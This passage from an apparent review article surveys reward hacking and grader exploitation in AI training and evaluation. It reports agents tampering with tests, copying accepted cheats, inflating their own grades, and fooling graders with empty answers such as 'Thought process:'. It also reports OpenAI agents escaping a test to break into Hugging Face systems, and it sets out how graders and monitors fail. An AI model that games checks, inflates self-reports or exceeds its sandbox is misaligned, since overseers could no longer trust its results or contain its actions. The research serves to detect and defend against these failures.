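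The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, never found the exploit in 10,000 single attempts, but with reflection it succeeded in 2% of runs. Stronger models using reflection found it in up to 97% of runs and needed fewer rounds, though the two strongest had only 32 runs each. Because honest work earned nothing, these figures measure how well a model can find an exploit when nothing else is rewarded, not how often it would choose to cheat if honest work could succeed. Without training, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini ever altered the program that calculated the reward.

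In 2024, more capable models seemed to hack more, but the picture in December 2026 is less simple. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating as interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping a limit. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives further figures.

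| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest current models cheat least, so a highly capable model doesn't have to cheat often. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that training matters a lot. But the 2024 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because McKee-Reid and colleagues gave models several attempts at tasks that rewarded only gaming, while Gray Swan counts cheating in runs of ordinary work. The new figures are at most evidence that some models seldom use exploits in these scenarios, not that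 capable models can't find them.

A low rate of cheating can still matter in a loop. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Even if the cheating were spread evenly, a loop that kept the highest-scoring of many runs could still select one that cheated, as best-of-n sampling does with a rare exploit.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute (AISI) found cheating attempts by every leading model in its evaluations of cybersecurity skills. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went beyond the scope of the exercise, and no prompt asked a model to cheat. A language model read the full record of each run to find violations. Because it may miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. AISI also warns that the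 harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, since more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### Correct answers that a rule rejects

A fixed check can also fail good work. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a different group from the one that tested self-correction, studied the rule-based programs that mark mathematical answers during training. These compare a model's final answer with the correct one. Two measures describe their errors:

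precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted,

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers.

Three widely used checking programs had a precision above 99% on answers from a strong open model, so nearly everything they accepted was right. But their recall averaged only 86%, meaning they rejected about one correct answer in seven, and it fell to 78% on the hardest set of problems. The rules often miss that two expressions mean the same thing, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces most such rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

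The problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve questions whose answers have more complicated forms. It is also worse outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, one of the programs accepted only 47% of the correct answers. GPT-4o supplied the labels for the mathematics sets, but its labels agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples.

How much false rejections harm training depends on which correct answers a program rejects. If it rejects a random 14% of them, the expected reward is 0.86 for a correct answer and roughly 0 for a wrong one, so the model still learns to favor correct answers, but more slowly. If it rejects every correct answer in a certain form, those answers earn the same reward as wrong ones, and the model learns to avoid the form or give up on the problems that need it.

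Huang and colleagues combined the rules with a small language model that reconsidered only the answers the rules had rejected. They trained one model with the rules alone and another with the combination, then tested both on six sets of mathematics problems. The average score rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the combination. Most of the gain therefore came from the rules, despite their errors. Correcting some of the false rejections added a modest gain but made training take about a quarter longer.

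This arrangement reverses part of Wahi's, in which a rejection by code is final. In mathematics, a rule can be trusted more when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one, so it makes sense to let a model overturn the rejections. But the model can also make mistakes, and some model graders in the same study accepted meaningless answers during training.

### Tests, rubrics, users and agents compared

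Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, compares fixed checks with other graders for programming agents. It judges each by three standards: whether developers can produce its verdicts cheaply in large numbers, how much of the user's intention it captures, and whether its verdicts hold up as the author model gets better at exploiting them. Most graders meet only two. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but capture little of the intention. Model graders are cheap and capture more, but a stronger author model can exploit them. Expert reviewers capture the intention and are hard to fool, but they are too slow and expensive. The team tried four kinds of grader in training:

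| Grader | Kind of work | Why the team used it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Repairing existing software | Clear results, easy to produce in bulk | Agents can find the solution or alter the tests |
| Rubrics, with a model that operates the page in a browser | Web pages | Covers appearance and behaviour | Graders that only read the code reward length |
| Reactions of users | Everyday work with agents | Comes from the people who set the task | Developers have to infer it from replies and actions |
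| An agent that inspects the code | Large programs built from a specification | Can examine requirements that no list of tests covers | Its verdicts are only approximate |

The results for unit tests are the most detailed. The team built its tests from real repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each test had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one, but this didn't guarantee that it fit the written task. Some tests demanded behaviour the task never mentioned, and some expected the original programmer's spelling mistake. No agent could work out these requirements from the instructions, so a correct repair would fail.

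To find such tests, the team used an agent that read the task, explored the software and judged whether the tests matched the instructions. It also monitored what agents did while solving each task. After the team added both measures, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

If both figures are shares of all tasks, the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. The agent was solving about 50% more tasks by legitimate means, but a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the new measures had made it worse.

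Hacking didn't always work. In the team's training data, agents passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs, 72.3% of runs in which they retrieved an existing solution, and only 41.5% of runs in which they tampered with the testing software. Tampering didn't necessarily lower their chances, because agents may have tried it mainly on problems they couldn't solve.

The Qwen Team concludes from these results that no fixed reward can stay effective as the author model improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. The evidence supports this for tests of ordinary software but not for every fixed check, because a proof compiler doesn't become less reliable when a model gets better at mathematics. The team also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide every question about what an arbitrary program does. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but a particular program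 that comes with a proof can still be checked. Most software is hard to check this way because nobody has written down exactly what it should do.

### Hiding, isolating and repairing the checks

People who favour fixed checks can answer that most of these failures have practical remedies. A parser can stop with an error when a score is missing. Developers can hide the tests that decide whether a program is good enough, and keep the scoring code where the agent can't change it. SpecBench gives this reply some support, since hidden tests run by ordinary code exposed the fake compiler immediately.

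However, hidden tests lose value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 programs would each pass 60% of all possible tests, and a developer runs each one on its own set of 100 hidden tests. Chance alone spreads the measured pass rates with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The top scorer will get about 69% on average, although it is no better than the others. The agent never sees the tests, but the selection still favours programs that happen to suit them. A final set of tests that plays no part in the choice avoids this, but it requires writing more tests.

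Who writes the tests also matters. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely prepare tests before asking an AI tool for code, so the tool often writes both. If the model misunderstands the request, it can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the test will pass. A person still has to check whether either one matches what the user wanted.

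Isolation is hard to achieve, and a barrier that held against one model may not hold against a later one. Before training, the Qwen Team removed later changes from each piece of software's history, because those changes could reveal the repair, and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. Agents still found other shortcuts. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

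The remaining remedy is to add a check after each failure. Wahi's system now tests whether a revised prompt still specifies the same form of output, which would prevent the crash over the list of findings. Developers can also look for failures in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks so that code can detect when an agent uses one, without needing a person or a model grader to recognise it. Like Wahi's impossible cases, this uses a weakness to detect cheating. It measures how willing an agent is to cheat, but it can't detect an exploit that nobody planted.

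Catching a cheat may also come too late if other agents can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

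The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with no shared submissions, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, the rate was 34%, close to the 33% who cheated with nothing to copy. Whether that exposure did harm depends on how often the same agents would have cheated without it. For loops that store earlier attempts, a sensible precaution is to remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as fail it. This removes a warning about what the check forbids, but also a working example of how to get round it.

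## Does it help to separate the author from the grader?

Supporters of model grading tend to read a loop's rising scores as a sign of better work, while critics tend to suspect that the grader is being gamed. Both have reason to worry when the same model writes and grades, because it may miss the same flaw both times. If this is the problem, grading with a different model or in a fresh conversation would be an easy fix. Rajasekaran's web-page system already assigned the two roles to separate agents, though both ran on Claude.

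The essay experiment of July 2024 raised this question. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, so its design is a better guide to current systems than its scores are.

### The essay experiment

Jane Pan and colleagues ran the loop described earlier on 23 student essays, using the same model as author and grader. Both roles received the rubric and some sample essays with scores, and neither was told that the other was a language model.

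The researchers varied how much of the earlier exchange each role could see. The author saw either the last round or the last three, and so did the grader, which gave four settings. With 23 essays in each, every model produced 92 trajectories of six versions. The researchers then compared three kinds of score, all from 1 to 10:

| Score | Scorer | What the scorer saw | Effect on the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
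| In-loop | The model grader | The essay and earlier rounds | Steered them |
| Fresh | The same model with the same rubric | One essay alone | None |
| Human | Three readers per essay | One essay alone | None |

The 23 readers were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and they had passed a trial on essays of known quality. No reader saw two versions from the same trajectory, so nobody could reward an essay for seeming to improve.

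With GPT-3.5, the in-loop grader and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop scores then climbed well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The fresh scores, which came from the same model and rubric but with each essay graded alone, stayed close to the human scores throughout. The model therefore scored these essays too high only when it graded them inside the loop.

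Human readers agreed with the in-loop grader that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but on ideas, detail and voice they saw improvement stop after one round or reverse in the last few. The gap between human and in-loop scores was smaller for GPT-4. Its human scores lagged in the middle rounds but were rising by the end. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. They present most results as plots, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

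In one published trajectory, the author model changed a student's "I felt a shadow enveloping me" to "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me". The rewrite mostly rephrased what was there, but the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. Two rounds later the author model returned the essay unchanged and the grader lowered the same score from 9 to 7, so the in-loop scores were evidently noisy as well as inflated.

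### One model or one conversation?

Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that when the same model writes and grades an essay, it makes the same mistakes about quality in both roles, so the essay drifts toward text whose quality it misjudges.

Their results only partly fit this explanation. The gap between in-loop and human scores was clear when author and grader saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The model was the same in every setting, so sharing a model can't be enough to produce the gap. Extra context can't be enough either, since the unequal settings gave one role more to read than the setting where both saw one round.

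Another possibility is that a grader that can see its own earlier advice raises the score to stay consistent when the author follows it. But this effect would also appear when only the grader had the longer history, and in that case the gap was not significant. The researchers had suspected that a growing shared transcript outweighs the opening instructions that distinguish the two roles, so both misread the rubric in the same way. This explanation fits the pattern best, but they did not test it separately.

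The result for unequal histories is also weaker than it sounds, because a real gap may not be statistically significant. If the gap varies between essays with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average over 23 essays has a standard error of about 0.31, and a real gap of half a point would usually go undetected. Shared blind spots could also be necessary but not sufficient. The experiment can't settle this, because the author and the grader were always the same model.

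### Grading in a fresh conversation

A later study, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the model from that of the conversation more cleanly. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated each patch for correctness, while the projects' own tests determined whether it was correct. A model rated the same patch either in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message, or as a follow-up to the turn in which the model had written it.

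The ratings separated working patches from failing ones best when the model gave them in a new conversation. They scored 0.99 there, on a scale where 1 means every working patch outscored every failing one and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the following turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Most of the inflation in the ratings went to patches that failed their tests, the ones a grading loop most needs to catch.

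Across Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling a model that it had written something made little difference to its ratings. In the coding test, replacing the model's own earlier turn with another model's patch also left the measure at 0.99. The bias appeared when a model graded work it had actually just written, in the same conversation. They therefore recommend moving the work to a new context for grading, which doesn't require a second model. They tested single ratings without revisions, so the study can't show whether the bias grows from round to round.

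Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a smaller benefit with Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then had the model look for them. The measure combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct:

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| In a fresh session, seeing only the work | 28.6% |
| Once, in the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
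| Twice, in the session that produced the work | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat every alternative. Song later excluded one run of the single-review condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file. Without that run, the advantage over a single review is not significant (p = 0.26), but the advantage over a repeated review is significant (p = 0.004). Many grading loops use repeated review in one session. But the planted errors were not the model's own mistakes, so this test provides little evidence about blind spots that an author and a grader share.

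### Overrating without a long history

A fresh look at each draft doesn't always help. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran six models through ten rounds of self-refinement on translation, on writing sentences from a list of concepts, and on mathematics. At each step the model saw only the latest text or feedback, and the loop kept a revision only if the model's own score for it went up. They defined self-bias as the average overestimate,

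Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the true quality of output i and E[θ̂ᵢ] is the score the model is expected to give it. For translation, scores run from −25 (many severe errors) to 0 (none). A graduate student scored samples of translations from Yoruba into English, which gave these overestimates:

| | Before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
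| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The translations had not measurably improved, though they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. In one example, the Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" but left the mistakes. The human score stayed at −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to 0.

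This looks like a simple shared blind spot. A model that hasn't learned the Yoruba for "four months old" will get it wrong as a translator and miss the error as a grader, even in a fresh conversation. Essays in English don't require such knowledge, which may be why grading in a fresh conversation worked there.

But the growth in bias could also come from selection. The loop kept only revisions that scored higher, so it would collect overestimates even if the grader's errors were random, as best-of-n sampling does. When Llama 2 7B chose among its own translations, its average overestimate rose from 8.75 with one sample to 20.9 with 32. Xu and colleagues also didn't have an unrelated model grade the same drafts under the same conditions, so they can't distinguish favouritism from a general inability to grade Yoruba translations.

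Their closest test of favouritism used translations from an outside system, which GPT-4 and Gemini at first rated too low. After the models paraphrased these translations, their ratings became more generous relative to the true quality. The models may have favoured the paraphrases because the wording was familiar. But the paraphrases were also worse translations, and a grader that failed to notice the drop in quality would produce the same pattern.

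When a separate program with access to a correct translation reported the location, type and severity of each error, the overestimates shrank and the translations improved. The program had information the models lacked, so the result supports giving the grader more information more than it supports merely separating the grader from the author.

### Preferring familiar text

Whether models favour their own writing is easier to test outside a feedback loop. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries and guessed which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

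All three also favoured their own summaries. Even without human ratings, we can tell that quality can't explain all of this preference. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. If both applied the same standard, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one model is biased toward its own output.

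Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. In another test, they swapped the labels naming each summary's source. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name, but there was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. The researchers accept that this evidence doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

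A competing explanation for self-preference is that models grade badly on the questions they answer badly. A model's wrong answers come mostly from questions it doesn't understand, and on those questions it may approve any wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each grader's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. The bias was less widespread than earlier work implied, since only 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

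A grader's preference for its own model family can also be small or absent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured its own family's comments 2.78% less than other graders did. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, never lets a model score its own family. That rule suits a ranking, where the answers are already written, but in a feedback loop the author model can still adapt to a grader from another family.

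### When the grade is the reward

Training offers a more direct way to inflate a grade, because a model can learn to award itself top marks. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news under three conditions:

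- In *Control*, an outside measure set the reward.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded itself, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade was the reward.

If honest work earns at most r, with r below 1, a model that always reports a perfect 1 earns at least 1 − r more at every step. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Mistral also inflated its grades but still reached 75% on arithmetic, so a model can learn to do the task while also learning to inflate its grades.

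Models' grades for their own summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when those grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because accuracy was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words scores low. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is more reliable evidence because it isolates the effect of control over the reward.

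This is a strong reason not to let a model in training set its own reward. It is weaker evidence about the essay loop, where the grader gained nothing from a high score and nobody changed the weights. A reader commenting on *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, an online summary of the study, asked whether two models that graded each other would inflate their grades too. The person who replied predicted that they would, because each model's influence would pass through the other, but the study had not tested this.

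### Graders from other model families

The broadest comparison of related and unrelated graders is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured how much a grader helps when the author model keeps sampling answers until the grader accepts one:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

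Suppose 60% of an author model's answers are right, and a grader accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain drops to 9 points.

Gains were largest when the grader came from another model family and smallest when models graded themselves. The more an author's solutions resembled the grader's own, the more wrong answers the grader accepted. Training for reasoning made models worse at screening their own answers and better at screening answers from other families.

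Part of this contrast may come from the comparison itself. When a strong model grades itself, the author is also strong, which leaves little to gain, while the average for other families includes weaker authors. Strong models may also have checked their work already. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each attempt was independent, so Lu and colleagues did not test what happens when the author revises in response to the grader.

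Even unrelated models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that errors grow more similar as models become more capable. Using a grader from a different model family may therefore provide less independence than it once did.

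How much does independence buy? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the chance that two graders both accept the same false claim. If their false-positive rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each grader accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors on false claims have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one grader's false-positive rate reduces it to 6.3%.

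Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models within a family and across families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The rate of shared acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. The models judged fixed claims that nobody had written to get their approval, so the test shows how little changing families helped before any optimisation began.

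Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, added the optimisation. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, graded its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Other graders then marked the wrong answers:

| Grader | Accepted before training | Accepted after |
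|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the author model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers had become more convincing to models that played no part in the training. Zhou concludes that all graders of this kind share a blind spot. The table supports a weaker claim, because Llama's rate rose by only 9 points, about a third of the author model's 26-point rise. The panel's figure also comes from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65%.

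Zhou also trained the author model against Llama's verdicts, after which Llama overstated the model's accuracy by 40 points. Based on the rates in the table, Llama would probably have overstated the untrained model's accuracy by about 33 points. Self-grading raised the overstatement from 51 points to 74, so a separate grader may have slowed the inflation considerably, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of problems. Training against the whole panel went badly, with the panel accepting 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%.

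Changing the grading procedure helped much more than changing the grader. Even when told to recompute the answer, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The method needs a grader that can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them on its own. A weaker grader did worse with the method in a programming test. The method also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, which an essay doesn't have.

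A different grader may not help if the damage comes from rewriting itself. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code, grade the result and revise it seven times. On financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on a more varied set it barely changed. GPT and Claude graders later scored the stored versions of the financial tables, and the versions they scored highest were no better than a random choice. The two strongest graders covered only 75 tables each, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage. In a separate run, Kim replaced the grader's comments with an instruction to improve the table, and the loss was the same on the 99 tables common to both runs.

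### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies does all three of the following: run a revision loop with graders from different model families, vary the shared history, and have people score the drafts blind. The essay experiment could be extended to do this with two models, A and B, that grade about equally accurately. Each would write essays for itself and for the other to grade, which makes four pairings. The grader would see the earlier rounds in half the runs and only the current draft in the rest. Human readers would score the first and last versions blind.

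Let G(a, g) be the rise in the score from grader g minus the rise in the human score, when model a is the author. The effect of using one model for both roles is then

½[G(A, A) + G(B, B)] − ½[G(A, B) + G(B, A)].

Each model appears once as author and once as grader on both sides of the minus sign, so a lenient grader or an author that tends to write ornate prose doesn't distort the result. A clearly positive value would mean that using one model in both roles makes the inflation worse. Comparing this value between the two halves would show whether it depends on a shared conversation. The experiment would need several pairs of models and many more than 23 essays. It would also need a group of essays that the author model revises without comments, to measure the harm from rewriting alone.

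If shared blind spots are the main cause, mixed pairs should inflate scores only a little, even with a full shared history. If the conversation is the main cause, mixed pairs with a shared history should inflate scores about as much as single models do, and grading without that history should fix both. If every pairing inflates scores with or without a shared history, the graders would seem to have the same weaknesses, which separating the roles can't remove.

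## Does a more accurate grader resist exploitation?

Using a different model or a fresh conversation can remove some of a grader's errors, but not those it makes regardless of who wrote the work. Developers can also try to improve the grader by rewriting its rubric, changing the form of its answer, training it on examples of good grading or switching to a stronger model. The essay experiment gave some reason for hope, since the grader's scores drifted less from the readers' scores with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

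Developers usually judge a grader by how often it agrees with people, or with known correct answers, on a sample of ordinary work. An error too rare to appear in that sample can still come to dominate a loop's output, as it can with best-of-n sampling.

### Six rounds of calibration

Even ordinary agreement with reference scores can be hard to raise. Wahi tried to improve the grader that scored code from 1 to 5 and had been too generous towards tidy-looking code. In each round, Wahi ran the grader on 54 code repositories, compared its scores with reference scores, looked at the mismatches and changed the grader's prompt. Exact agreement is the share of repositories where the two scores matched, and average error is the mean distance between them.

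| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify the code step by step | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
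| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 targeted mistakes the grader had made, and none of them raised exact agreement. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric's wording alone and only reversed the order of the answer, so that the grader gave its reasons before its score. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Reasons written after the score can only justify a number the model has already chosen, so putting them first lets them influence it. Wahi argues that a grader can ignore a rubric's advice, but it can't write the score first when the format puts the reasons first.

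The gain is smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to 25 matching repositories at the start, 23 in round 5 and 28 in round 6. The new order therefore produced five more matches than round 5, the worst round, and three more than the original rubric. Repeated runs of Wahi's other tests usually differed by no more than one case, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weak because Wahi ran each version only once.

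Another problem is that a model produced most of the reference scores. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures agreement with another model, and a grader that shared that model's mistakes would get credit for them. On the 15 repositories used for tuning, the grader matched 12 of the reference scores (80%). If those 12 matches are among the 28 in round 6, the grader matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the lower agreement to overfitting to the small tuning set, though the switch from human to model-made references could also have contributed.

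Wahi has since proposed splitting the grader into four roles, but has not tested the design. An Examiner lists the facts about the code without judging them, an Advocate argues for the highest score the facts allow, a Challenger argues for a low one, and an Adjudicator decides. If the Challenger's evidence of a serious leak holds up, the score for robustness cannot exceed 2. Similar caps had already failed with a single grader in rounds 3 and 5. The new design no longer lets the grader decide how much a leak matters, but a language model still has to find the leak.

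### Graders that accept an empty answer

In many training systems, the grader has a simpler job. Given a question and its correct answer, it decides whether the author model's response matches that answer. The reward is 1 if the grader decides that it does and 0 otherwise. Developers use a model for this because fixed rules reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form, as the study of rule-based checking programs found.

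*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, failed badly at this seemingly easy job. The author model stopped solving problems, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept marking as correct.

The researchers then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and several such openings, to a range of graders on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was an error. The false-positive rates on one set, which covers many school and university subjects, were:

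| Grader | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Master-RM 7B (trained on empty answers too) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

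A larger model was not a safer grader, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty answers more than five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. The paper's abstract lists o1 and Claude among the graders that fail. Both did far better than the open models on this set but were still fooled sometimes, and on a second set o1 accepted the answer "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

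Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the grader's prompt helped considerably. This may be because a capable grader solves the question itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and outputs yes, largely ignoring the response. That would also explain why the larger Qwen model did worse.

Asking the grader to reason before its verdict, the kind of change that improved Wahi's grader on ordinary code, didn't reliably help it reject empty answers and sometimes made it worse at doing so. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts was no more reliable. If a grader has a 70% chance of accepting a lone colon as an answer, adding more votes makes acceptance more likely, because most of the votes will usually be wrong.

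Retraining worked better. Multi-sub RM learned to grade from 160,000 examples labelled by Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted half of the empty answers in the table, yet Multi-sub RM accepted almost none. A trained grader therefore doesn't have to inherit this weakness from the model that labelled its examples. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 more examples, each pairing the first sentence of a model's solution with the label "no". None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

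The paper slightly overstates its retrained graders' accuracy when it describes their error as near zero everywhere. On the second set of questions, the 32-billion-parameter version accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. Testing ten known strings also can't rule out that an author model might find others the graders would wrongly accept.

### Which error the author model finds first

A false-positive rate describes only the grader. An author model that never writes a colon as its whole answer can't discover that the grader accepts one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two facts in one number, which they call *exposure*:

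exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses the author model writes in each training step, p is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and f is the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

Suppose the author model writes 256 responses a step. It answers with a lone "{" 2% of the time, and the grader accepts this 69% of the time. It writes only "Thought process:" 0.5% of the time, and the grader accepts that 86% of the time. The exposures are

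256 × 0.02 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5 and 256 × 0.005 × 0.86 ≈ 1.1.

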